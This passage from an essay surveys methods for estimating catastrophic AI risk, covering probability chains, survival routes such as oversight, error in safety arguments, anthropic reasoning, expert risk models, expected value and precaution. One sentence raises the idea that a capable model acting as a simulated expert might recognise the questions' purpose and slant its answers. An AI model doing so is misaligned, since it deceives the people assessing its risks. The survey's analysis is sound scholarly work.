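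| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's answer was therefore about 5 per cent, though he later raised it to more than 10 per cent. Small changes in the estimates are enough to produce such an increase, since adding ten percentage points to the probability of each of the first five claims gives 12 per cent.

Splitting the same story into more steps can make it look less likely, even though nothing about the world has changed. People are often reluctant to call a speculative claim more than 80 per cent likely. If they apply that limit to ten steps in a row, the product cannot exceed 11 per cent, and with twenty steps it cannot exceed about 1 per cent.

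Estimating each step also requires imagining that the earlier ones have happened, which is hard. By the fifth claim, Carlsmith's reader has to picture a world in which AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage and people have still not dealt with the problem. Someone who pictures today's world instead will probably give too low a number. The chain also covers only one route to disaster, so the risk from others, such as misuse by a small group, would have to be added separately.

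### Counting the ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, turn the exercise round and ask how humanity might escape. They consider four possibilities:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so powerful.
- **Alignment:** very powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying us.
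- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable any system that has destructive goals.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If each has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding once the previous ones have failed, the probability of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25 per cent. A pessimist who gives each a 10 per cent chance gets 66 per cent, and a strong optimist who gives each 90 per cent gets 0.01 per cent. Chances between 5 and 25 per cent give a probability of destruction between 32 and 81 per cent (Cappelen and colleagues misstate the lower figure as 24).

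Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist's view is unreasonable, because each way of avoiding catastrophe has its own difficulty. A technical plateau is hard to rely on because investment is huge, AI might improve itself, and forecasters have a record of underestimating AI progress. A ban would need countries and companies to give up an advantage over their rivals. Alignment is difficult because powerful AI systems might compete with people for resources, and oversight would have to become more reliable as the systems grew stronger. Someone who sees an 80 per cent chance that either a technical plateau or a ban will prevent catastrophe must also believe that alignment or oversight would succeed more than 75 per cent of the time to keep the risk under 5 per cent.

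This method tends to raise the estimated probability of catastrophe, because it treats any escape route missing from the list as one that fails. Adding a fifth route with a 50 per cent chance would halve the 6.25 per cent figure, and Cappelen and colleagues accept that there may be other routes. Under their method, the sceptic has to explain how humanity will survive, whereas under Carlsmith's chain the worried person has to explain how it will not. It would be a mistake to compare the two results directly, because Cappelen and colleagues look ahead a few thousand years and count near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices as catastrophes.

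Either method can be badly wrong if the steps share a cause. Suppose there is an even chance that the pessimist or the strong optimist is right about how hard AI safety is. Each escape route, considered alone, has a 50 per cent chance of failing. Multiplying the four chances together gives 6.25 per cent, but the correct answer is the average of the pessimist's 66 per cent and the optimist's 0.01 per cent, which is about 33 per cent. If the first route fails, the pessimist is probably right, so the other routes are likely to fail too. The formula used by Cappelen and colleagues allows for this, but only if people revise each probability in light of the earlier failures.

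### The chance that the argument is wrong

An estimate can also fail because the whole argument behind it is flawed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how much this matters when the stated risk is tiny. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Either A is true or it isn't, so the probability of X is the sum of two parts:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

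By the definition of conditional probability, this becomes

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

A safety report gives only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe X if the report's argument A is correct. Suppose that figure is one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, then the possibility of a flaw adds a risk of one in a million. The total risk is about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong.

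Mistakes are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They distinguish errors in the calculation, the model and the underlying theory. At the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, physicists expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old before anyone knew that radioactive decay heats it.

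If a middling estimate rests on a mistaken argument, the true risk could just as easily be lower as higher, but a figure of one in a billion has almost no room to fall. Allowing for error also lowers very high estimates. If someone's argument implies a 99 per cent chance of doom, but has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong, in which case the risk is 10 per cent, the overall figure is 81 per cent. The strong optimist's 0.01 per cent changes far more in relative terms. With a 10 per cent chance of error, and a risk of 5 per cent if the argument fails, it rises about fiftyfold to 0.5 per cent, while an estimate of 10 per cent would hardly change under the same assumptions.

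The weakest part of the calculation is P(X|not A), the probability of the catastrophe if the best available argument fails. There is seldom much evidence about it, and Ord and colleagues admit that it is the hardest term to estimate. Their formula is a theorem of probability, but the accuracy of the corrected figure depends on the guesses used to calculate it.

### The collider safety reports

Ord and colleagues tested their idea on particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven, some people feared that it might create a "killer strangelet", a speck of exotic matter that would convert the Earth into more of itself. Physicists had theoretical reasons to think this impossible. They also pointed out that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe, yet the Moon and stars have survived. From the observed rate of exploding stars, one team calculated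 that the risk was below two in a billion per year of operation.

That calculation took about 30 steps. If each had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, there was a 0.3 per cent chance of an error somewhere. Even if such an error left only a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the possibility of an error would add three in a billion to the risk, more than the stated limit. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) makes a similar argument about the later Large Hadron Collider in Geneva, concluding that the upper bound on the risk comes mostly from the chance that the safety assessment is flawed. The actual risk may be lower, because the collider could be harmless even if the assessment is flawed.

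In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the physicist Adrian Kent had already found problems with how the Brookhaven reports used their numbers. He stresses that the cosmic-ray calculations gave upper bounds, not estimates, and were compatible with a risk of zero. But anyone who relies on a bound alone should ask whether they would go ahead if the risk were really that high. Over the collider's ten-year life, the bound was two in 100 million. With six billion people then alive, a risk that high would mean 120 expected deaths, which Kent doubts the public would have accepted for a physics experiment.

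Some of the reassurances were wrong. The team with the two-in-100-million bound wrote that running the collider for 500 million years would be safe. That is 50 million ten-year runs, and at the upper bound the expected number of disasters is one. Another team wrote that a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". *The Black Hole Case* (2009) puts the same bound at 1 in 5,000. After Kent's criticism, the team tightened its calculation tenfold and withdrew the phrase (*The Black Hole Case*, 2009). But as Kent understood it, the US government had authorised the experiment based partly on the original version.

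Kent did not dispute the theoretical case against strangelets, and nobody has found a reason to think that the collider was dangerous. He objected that small numbers had made weak reasoning look precise. The best remedy is to have several arguments that would not all fail for the same reason, as in Giddings and Mangano's 2008 analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider. They argued that any such black holes would evaporate. If they didn't evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have revealed the danger. If they neither evaporated nor kept a charge, the survival of dense stars showed that black holes able to consume the Earth quickly could not exist.

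AI developers have no equivalent of the cosmic-ray evidence, because nothing like advanced AI has occurred in nature. They can still use independent arguments. For example, a test of what a model can do and a study of its internal workings could support each other, as long as they don't both depend on the same mistaken assumption.

### What survivors can learn from surviving

The cosmic-ray argument had another gap, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed five years after the Brookhaven collider started running. The Earth's survival doesn't by itself show that planet-destroying accidents are rare, because even if they were common, every observer would be living on a planet that had escaped. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this with a model of when planets form. If such accidents were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. They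 concluded that the risk from colliders was below one in a trillion per year.

Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom generalised the point in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), applying it to dangers such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. Suppose a disaster has probability p of striking during some period, and intelligent life has probability q of surviving or still emerging if it does. Among the worlds that end up with observers, the share with a disaster in their past is

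pq / (1 − p + pq)

Suppose a disaster has a 50 per cent chance of happening (p), and observers have a 10 per cent chance of surviving it if it does (q). Only about 9 per cent of surviving observers would then find the disaster in their past. Those who took this record at face value would badly underestimate the danger. As q approaches zero, the disaster disappears from survivors' records, however common it is.

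The philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects this conclusion in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). He argues that the missing histories do not bias estimates from the historical record, because our survival is itself evidence. Suppose a disaster that nobody could survive has a probability of either 50 per cent or 1 per cent. The chance that we would be here with a clean record is 50 per cent in the first case and 99 per cent in the second. Our existence therefore favours the lower risk by about two to one, as it would for an indestructible observer watching from outside. A well-known philosophical example is a prisoner who survives a firing squad of fifty marksmen. He could never have observed his own death, but he still has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose.

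The disagreement is over what we have learned. If the evidence is that this planet survived, Thomas's calculation seems right. A defender of the anthropic shadow might reply that in a large enough universe some planet was bound to survive, and that we should reason as if we were a random pick from the observers who exist. On that view, our survival is much weaker evidence that the risk is low. The choice between these views matters for asteroids and nuclear near-misses, where people draw on long records. The record for AI is so short that our survival so far is little reassurance even on Thomas's reading.

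### Building a model of the risk

Researchers at the non-profit SaferAI have tried to replace a single guess about AI risk with many smaller ones. The method set out by Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios that represent a wider danger, each with an attacker, a target and a type of attack.
2. Divide each scenario into quantities that experts can estimate.
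3. Estimate the risk without AI, using past incidents where possible.
4. Choose indicators of what AI can do, usually scores on standard tests called benchmarks.
5. Ask experts how a model with a given score would change each quantity.
6. Combine the answers into a range for the total risk.

The expected yearly damage from misuse is the number of attackers multiplied by the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. Suppose 100 groups each make ten attempts a year, 2 per cent of attempts succeed and each success costs $1 million. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raises those figures to 150 groups, 20 attempts, 4 per cent and $1.2 million, the expected damage rises about sevenfold, to $144 million, although no single figure has more than doubled.

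In the fifth step, experts suppose that a certain benchmark task is the hardest an AI model can solve, and estimate how likely an attacker using that model would be to succeed. They answer alone, discuss their reasons and answer again, giving a best guess and a plausible range. A Monte Carlo simulation then repeatedly draws a value from each range and calculates the damage. The result might be a 10 per cent chance that damage exceeds $1 billion in a year. A single risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work, so Murray and colleagues also tried using language models as simulated experts.

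The companion paper on cyberattacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), describes a study of one scenario with nine security experts. In a separate check, Murray and colleagues secretly altered three of twelve baseline probabilities before showing them to a reviewer, who objected to all three. This suggests an expert can recognise a bad estimate in a field with plenty of history, but loss of control lacks that history.

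The method is also likely to understate extreme harm. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that it favours familiar scenarios, treats many quantities as independent and captures uncertainty about averages better than it captures rare, enormous losses. It also has no term for routes to disaster that nobody has modelled, so it estimates only P(X|A) in the notation of Ord and colleagues. That omission may be acceptable when estimating next year's ransomware losses, but the missing term could account for most of the risk of extinction.

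A workshop of 22 experts examined these problems, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) sets out what remains unsolved. Validation is the hardest problem. Insurers can compare a flood model with past floods, but modellers of AI catastrophe are trying to prevent the only events that could confirm their predictions. They can test parts of a model, for instance by measuring how much AI helps novice hackers, or check whether a small change in an input greatly changes the result. Neither check would reveal a route to catastrophe that the model leaves out.

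Correlations between quantities are also hard to estimate. A model with five quantities has ten pairs that might be related, and one with ten quantities has 45. Most modellers assume independence, although an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Including these correlations would require more guesses. Most models also describe a single moment, while real attackers and defenders keep adapting. And because no list of scenarios is complete, many of the experts' methods may give only a lower bound on the total risk, while a regulator deciding whether a system is safe enough needs an upper bound.

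Using language models to simulate experts would make the work cheaper, but Jackson and colleagues warn that it would be circular, because the models resemble the systems under assessment. A more capable model might also recognise the purpose of the questions and slant its answers. Human experts have biases too, but no such direct connection with the system they are judging.

The workshop's most practical suggestion was to build several models on different assumptions, as climate scientists do. If their estimates of the total risk differ, comparing them shows which assumptions matter. The same safeguard may still reduce the risk most in every model. A developer could then choose between stronger security and closer monitoring without knowing whether the total risk was 1 per cent or 10 per cent, though comparing safeguards would not be enough to decide whether to build the system at all.

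## Expected value and very small probabilities

Whether to build a dangerous system, and how much to spend on making it safer, depends on the stakes as well as the odds. Some philosophers think extinction would be so bad that even a tiny change in its probability should outweigh almost anything else. Others think any method that leads to this conclusion must be flawed. The calculation should also include the benefits of AI, which could be enormous too.

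### The argument from stakes

The argument that reducing existential risk deserves priority has five premises:

1. If humanity survives, far more people could live in the future than are alive today.
2. Their lives would be good overall and would matter as much as ours, so it would be a great loss if they never lived.
3. An existential catastrophe would destroy most of that value.
4. People alive today can lower the probability of such a catastrophe.
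5. The best option is the one with the highest expected value, even if most of that value comes from unlikely outcomes.

Suppose $1 billion spent on mosquito nets would save 500,000 lives. The same money spent on AI safety would save as many lives in expectation if it lowered the chance of extinction by 1 in 16,000, counting only the eight billion people alive now. Suppose also that the Earth could support a billion people at a time for another billion years, each living for a century. That makes 10¹⁶ future lives, and the spending on AI safety would match the nets if it lowered the chance of extinction by 1 in 20 billion.

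Bostrom used similar arithmetic in 2013, when he wrote that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives (quoted by the mathematician Olle Häggström in *Full speed ahead!*). If we count only people alive today, the same reduction would save 80 lives in expectation. This version of the argument needs a much larger reduction in risk, but it doesn't depend on the second premise, which many philosophers reject because they doubt that anyone loses out by never existing.

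Bostrom drew a rule of thumb from the argument, which he calls Maxipok: maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. William MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue against it in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). They divide the benefit of an action x, compared with doing nothing, into two parts:

ΔEV = (Pₓ − P_b)K_b + Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b)

P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if we avoid it. The subscript b marks their values if we do nothing. The first part of the sum is the gain from a better chance of survival. The second part, which maxipok leaves out, is the gain from a better future if we survive.

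In their example, a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1 per cent to zero, but its authoritarian control would make the future permanently 5 per cent worse. If a good future is worth 100, removing the risk adds 1 to the expected value and the authoritarian control subtracts 5. Maxipok favours the world government even though it lowers the expected value of the future by 4. The world government would be worth having only if it removed a risk of more than 5 per cent.

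Maxipok would work well if nearly all possible futures were either excellent or close to worthless. Bostrom has suggested that good enough civilisations might all drift towards the best one, and he accepts that the concept of existential risk is less useful if they don't. MacAskill and Assadi reply that a permanent dictator could produce almost any quality of future, depending on what the dictator wanted. Their objection seems right, but most of the argument from stakes still holds. The objection means that there are also other ways to affect the long-term future, such as keeping power over AI widely distributed.

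### Pascal's mugging

The fifth premise causes problems when the probabilities are small enough. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, which Eliezer Yudkowsky devised and Bostrom developed, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon tells his victim that if she hands over £10, he will use magic tomorrow to give her something worth £10¹⁷. She thinks there is one chance in 10¹⁵ that he is telling the truth. Her expected return is £100, so by expected value she should pay. If she thinks the chance is smaller, he can promise a larger reward.

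One response is to believe larger promises less. If every tenfold increase in the mugger's promise makes it at least ten times less believable, raising the offer never makes it more attractive. That may well be the right attitude to muggers, but probabilities may not always fall that fast, and when they don't, a person who follows expected value has to pay.

### Reckless, timid or inconsistent

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that every alternative to expected value has a serious drawback of its own. In its example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but has a 0.999 probability of working. Each later swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 1,000 swaps, the ticket still has a 37 per cent chance of working. After 50,000,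 it is worth 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years if it works, but the chance of that is less than one in 10²¹, so the holder almost certainly dies that night.

Each swap looks like a bargain, yet the whole series looks mad. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any way of ranking such gambles must have at least one of three properties:

- **Recklessness:** for any guaranteed benefit, however good, and any chance above zero, however tiny, some finite prize is large enough to make the gamble better.
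- **Timidity:** at some point, no increase in the prize can make up for even a slight fall in the chance of winning it.
- **Non-transitivity:** A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

The proof follows the devil's method. Unless we are timid, a large enough prize can always make up for a slight fall in probability. Repeating this step brings the probability as close to zero as we like, and each gamble is better than the last. If "better than" is transitive, the final gamble is better than the original certainty, so we are reckless.

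Maximizing expected value is reckless if there is no limit to how good an outcome can be, and timid if there is one. A limit seems reasonable for some goods, since a person might gain little from a second million years of life. It is much less plausible for suffering. Beckstead and Thomas point out that further years of misery don't seem any less bad just because many came before them.

Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, accepts recklessness, which he calls fanaticism. Harris's *Summary* of the paper illustrates the choice with two charities. One distributes mosquito nets and will very probably save a life with a donation of £1,500. The other wants to simulate brains on computers so that valuable life can continue indefinitely. It will almost certainly fail, but its expected value is higher. Wilkinson's view favours the second charity, and he defends it by showing what its opponents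 must accept:

- They must turn down trades that look obviously good, such as one of the devil's swaps.
- They must either rank pairs of gambles with the same structure inconsistently or let absurdly small differences in probability decide the matter.
- Their choices can depend on remote events that nobody can affect, including events in ancient Egypt.
- They must often rank gambles differently from the way they already know they would rank them if they learned more.

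The Egyptian example is easiest to understand if the total value of all history has a limit. The happier the ancient Egyptians were, the closer the world already is to that limit, and the less a huge prize could add today. Someone deciding whether to fund a risky project might then have to consult an Egyptologist, which is absurd.

But fanaticism also has strange implications. Beckstead and Thomas show that it ranks any chance of an infinite reward, however small, above any guaranteed finite reward, and that it conflicts with some very plausible principles for comparing gambles. Even someone who thinks fanaticism is probably wrong will end up acting fanatically if they handle moral uncertainty by maximising expected value.

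The philosopher Bradley Monton would treat very small probabilities as zero, however large the prize. His main argument is that people who maximise expected value can needlessly ruin themselves, as the mugger's victim does when she keeps paying. But his rule is hard to apply because it is unclear whether to count repeated risks separately or together. Suppose we ignore any probability below one in a million, and a machine has a one-in-10-million chance of killing its owner each day. The daily risk is below the limit, but over 30 years the chance of death is about 1 in 900. Under Monton's rule, the owner would ignore the risk if she decided each morning whether to use the machine, but would count it if she decided once for all 30 years.

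The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), responds to the paradox by treating decision theory as a tool that fails when values are huge. People managed without it for most of history and can put it aside when it leads to bad results. This is sensible advice for Pascal's mugging, but it doesn't specify how large the values must be before the tool fails.

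### Is AI risk a case of this kind?

Common estimates of the probability of extinction from AI range from about 1 per cent to tens of per cent. They may be badly wrong, but they are far larger than one in 10¹⁵. People insure their houses against fires that are less likely than 1 per cent a year, and this isn't considered a case of Pascal's mugging. A government that could cut the risk from 5 per cent to 4.5 per cent would save 40 million present lives in expectation, without counting future generations.

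Most people have far less influence than a government. If 10,000 safety researchers together lower the risk by one percentage point, each lowers it by one in a million on average, which is equivalent to saving 8,000 present lives in expectation. If everyone ignored probabilities below 1 in 100,000, each researcher would have a reason not to do the work, and the whole reduction would be lost. The same reasoning would discourage people from voting, since a single vote rarely has more than a tiny chance of deciding a national election.

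The researcher's estimate of one in a million also has a better basis than the mugger's one in 10¹⁵, because it comes from dividing an effect that people can study, at least roughly, by the number of people who produce it. A stronger reason for caution is that the researcher's small effect may be to raise the risk. A safety technique that makes models easier to control may also make them more useful, which could speed up the race to build stronger ones. If a project has a 51 per cent chance of lowering the risk by one in a million and a 49 per cent chance of raising it by the same amount, the expected reduction is only one in 50 million.

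The case for large efforts to reduce AI risk doesn't rest on tiny probabilities, but arguments for an individual donation or career sometimes do. Those arguments become hard to trust when they rely on a guess about 10¹⁶ future people instead of evidence that the project works.

### Thorstad's objection to the size of the future

The philosopher David Thorstad attacks the first premise in *High risk, low reward*. People who think existential risk is high usually think that reducing it is enormously valuable. Thorstad argues that the first belief undermines the second, because if humanity faces high risk in every century, it is unlikely to last long whatever we do now.

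In the simplest version of his model, each century that humanity survives is worth v and carries the same risk r. The expected value of the future is then

V = v(1 − r) / r

If r is 20 per cent, the future is worth four centuries. Eliminating this century's risk, but no later risk, raises that to five. If r is 1 per cent, the same action raises it from 99 centuries to 100. The gain in both cases is one century's worth of value, which is good but far from astronomical.

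Even very small risks add up over long periods. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* gives the example of a 0.001 per cent chance of extinction in each thousand years. At that rate, humanity has only about a 0.0045 per cent chance of lasting a billion years. But its expected lifespan is still about 100 million years, so in this case persistent risk makes the stakes ten times smaller, but they are still huge.

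The value of reducing existential risk this century depends on what happens to the risk afterward. If it is 20 per cent now and then falls permanently to 0.01 per cent per century, surviving this century is worth 10,000 centuries in expectation, so eliminating the present risk adds 2,000. Thorstad calls the claim that risk is high now but will fall permanently to a low level the time of perils hypothesis. He accepts that it is the best defence of the argument from stakes, but doubts that it is true.

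Advanced AI could end the current period of high risk if well-designed systems help people prevent wars and stop new pandemics, but it could also increase the dangers. Nobody has good evidence about the level of risk thousands of years from now, and the claim that it will be very low for a very long time needs more support than its defenders have given. Thorstad's objection doesn't affect the value of protecting the eight billion people alive today, though, and that is enough to justify a great deal of work on AI safety.

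### Growth against extinction

If AI had no benefits, any real chance of extinction would be a reason not to build it. The economist Charles Jones weighed the benefits against the danger in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), a working paper that a journal published as *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year, and each year of using it carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction. It is best to keep going until

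v(c) = g / δ

Here g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk, c is consumption per person, and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans consume about $40,000 each a year and value a year of life at around $250,000, so v is now about 6. As people get richer, v rises because they have more to lose by dying, and they should stop using AI when v reaches g/δ, which is 10.

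How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people grow richer. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If today's consumption is 1, v is then 6 + ln c, which reaches 10 when people are 55 times richer. That takes 40 years, with a 33 per cent chance of extinction along the way. When γ is 2, v is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when people are only 57 per cent richer. They should then stop after four and a half years, with a 4 per cent chance of extinction along the way. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, g/δ is 5, and they should never start.

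Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk at the start. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting. "Longer lives" means AI also halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
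| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is above 1, the value of a year of life has an upper limit, so even infinite consumption adds little. When γ is 1 or less, that value has no limit, and infinite consumption is worth any risk short of certain extinction. This is again the choice between timidity and recklessness, and Jones finds the second result unappealing.

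Longer lives make much more difference than wealth because they aren't subject to the ceiling on the value of consumption. From one person's point of view, extinction and heart disease are both ways of dying, so a cut in one risk can make up for a rise in the other. Caring more about the future widens the gap between the two benefits. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, a much lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if AI doesn't extend life, but raises it from 30 to 91 per cent if it does. It rises in the second case because future generations would also live longer, and a planner who cares about them counts their extra years too.

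Jones made up the yearly risks for illustration, so his results are best read as a guide to which assumptions matter. He also treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. He notes that many people think extinction is worse, and those people should accept less risk than his table allows. The model also leaves out the option of waiting while AI becomes safer. Houlden added this option in a 2024 extension, and the results, after a correction to the code in August 2025, show that a pause is best in some cases.

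### Superintelligence for people alive now

Delaying AI leads to more deaths if the AI would have saved lives in the meantime. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would prevent all those deaths, a year's delay would lead to as many expected deaths as a 0.8 per cent chance of killing everyone. If it would prevent a tenth of them, the equivalent chance is 0.08 per cent.

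Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, examined this trade-off using only the interests of people who already exist. He compares humanity to a patient with a fatal heart condition who is considering a dangerous operation. Without superintelligence, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left. If it goes well, everyone could have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it at once increases life expectancy if the chance x of killing everyone satisfies

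(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

That is true of any risk below 97 per cent. If success would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit drops to 33 per cent.

Launching now or never are not the only options, so Bostrom adds the possibility of waiting. The risk starts at p₀ and safety research reduces it at a continuous rate r. Let m₀ be the death rate before superintelligence (1/40 a year) and m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). People alive now should launch when the risk has fallen to

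(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

For a starting risk of 50 per cent, the formula gives these results:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

Delays are short when safety research is very slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because the work is soon done. In the 10 per cent case, waiting raises life expectancy from 700 years to about 910, even though a fifth of the people alive at the start die before the launch.

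Bostrom's constant death rate of 1 in 40 a year probably overstates the harm of short delays. That is 2.5 per cent of people each year, but 62 million annual deaths among eight billion people is less than 0.8 per cent. With the lower rate, the best delay in the 10 per cent case grows from about nine years to 20. The best delay is probably somewhere in between, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age.

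In Bostrom's later models, caring less about the distant future usually lengthens the best delay, and so does aversion to risk, while a better quality of life after the launch shortens it. Giving priority to the worst off also favours an earlier date, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. Bostrom expects safety research to be most productive once developers have the finished system to study. He therefore recommends "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly to that point and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment.

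A pause also leaves existing AI systems in use. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) measures the resulting risk as a monthly chance of catastrophe. If that chance is 0.1 per cent, a six-month pause adds about 0.6 percentage points to the total risk. If researchers learn nothing during the pause, no safety benefit offsets the added risk.

### Replies to Bostrom

Bostrom's calculation considers little that people care about besides the length and quality of their own lives. Critics on the forum LessWrong pointed out that people also want their children to flourish and the world to continue. Bostrom answered that concern for children favours delay, while concern for ageing parents favours haste. He claims only that his viewpoint could be part of a broader view and is worth working out separately, not that it is the correct one.

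Another objection was that death may not be the worst outcome, because whoever controls superintelligence might use it to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If such a life would last 1,400 years and be as bad as the good future would be good, the highest acceptable chance of servitude is 49 per cent, half of Bostrom's limit for extinction. Other critics asked why Bostrom gave so little weight to longevity research that doesn't need superintelligence. He agreed that progress there would justify a longer wait. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on superintelligence, suggest in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* that dying people have a better chance with brain preservation.

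Leaving out future generations makes the largest difference. Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* considers the survival of humanity as a whole. On that view, ordinary deaths are no reason to hurry, and waiting is worthwhile as long as AI is becoming safer faster than other extinction risks build up. If those other risks amount to 0.1 per cent a year, and the risk from AI again starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the best delay is about 38 years, with a risk at launch of just under 1 per cent. For the same AI risk, Bostrom's model gives a delay of nine years and a risk at launch of 19 per cent. This disagreement is about whose lives count, so better forecasts could not settle it.

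Häggström accuses Bostrom of choosing a viewpoint that favours haste and then disowning the resulting recommendation. He also doubts that many people would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI disaster by 2030 in return for the prospect of living to 1,000. His strongest objection is that a company that launches superintelligence would make the choice for everyone without their consent, whereas a heart patient chooses whether to have an operation. He accepts that requiring unanimous consent would amount to a ban, so he proposes requiring the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

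## Precaution under uncertainty

Expected value calculations give little guidance when competent people's probability estimates differ by a factor of ten. The precautionary principle is meant for such cases. It is a family of rules that permit or require protective action before anyone has proved that an activity is harmful.

Germany built its environmental policy on an early version of the precautionary principle in the 1970s. Supporters of the principle point to dangers such as asbestos, where regulators waited for proof until it was too late to prevent much of the lung disease. Demanding exact numbers can also lead regulators to ignore a danger. *Uncertainty* (Farber, 2012) describes how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to discuss terrorist attacks on nuclear sites in its environmental impact statements because it could not quantify the risk.

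### Permitting, requiring and reversing the burden of proof

At a United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, governments agreed on the best-known wording of the precautionary principle. Under it, a government that faces a threat of serious or irreversible harm may not treat a "lack of full scientific certainty" as grounds for putting off cost-effective steps to protect the environment.

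The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* presents the Rio text alongside a stronger version, which about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin in 1998. They wrote that when "an activity raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", people should take precautions "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically", and that the activity's proponent, not the public, should bear the burden of proof.

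The Rio wording permits governments to act on incomplete evidence, but it hardly requires them to. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, point out that someone who takes no precautions still complies, as long as they don't give scientific uncertainty as their reason. A government could instead say that precautions would be unpopular. The Wingspread wording requires precautions and reverses the burden of proof, so opponents of an activity no longer have to show that it is dangerous. This usually means that a company must show its product is safe to an agreed standard, though critics sometimes take it to mean that the company must prove the product absolutely safe.

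The philosopher Neil Manson found the same structure in every version, according to Turner and Hartzell. A damage condition describes the harm, a knowledge condition sets how much people must know about the link between the activity and the harm, and a remedy says what to do if both conditions hold. Suppose a company wants to train a model with ten times the computing power of its last one. Three versions of the principle might read as follows:

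| Version | Damage condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permits action | Serious or irreversible harm | Some evidence of danger, short of proof | A regulator may impose safeguards on the training run |
| Requires action | Permanent loss of control | A credible way it could happen, with early signs in smaller models | The company must train in stages and stop for tests after each one |
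| Reverses the burden of proof | Permanent loss of control | The company has not shown that the chance is below an agreed limit | The company may not start |

Most of the argument is about the knowledge condition. If it requires strong evidence, the precautionary principle no longer applies to the uncertain cases it was written for. If a bare possibility is enough, the principle becomes what Manson calls the catastrophe principle, which has the same flaw as Pascal's wager. Pascal recommended belief in God as a precaution against hell, but for all anyone knows, God punishes people who believe out of caution. Likewise, any precaution might itself lead to catastrophe.

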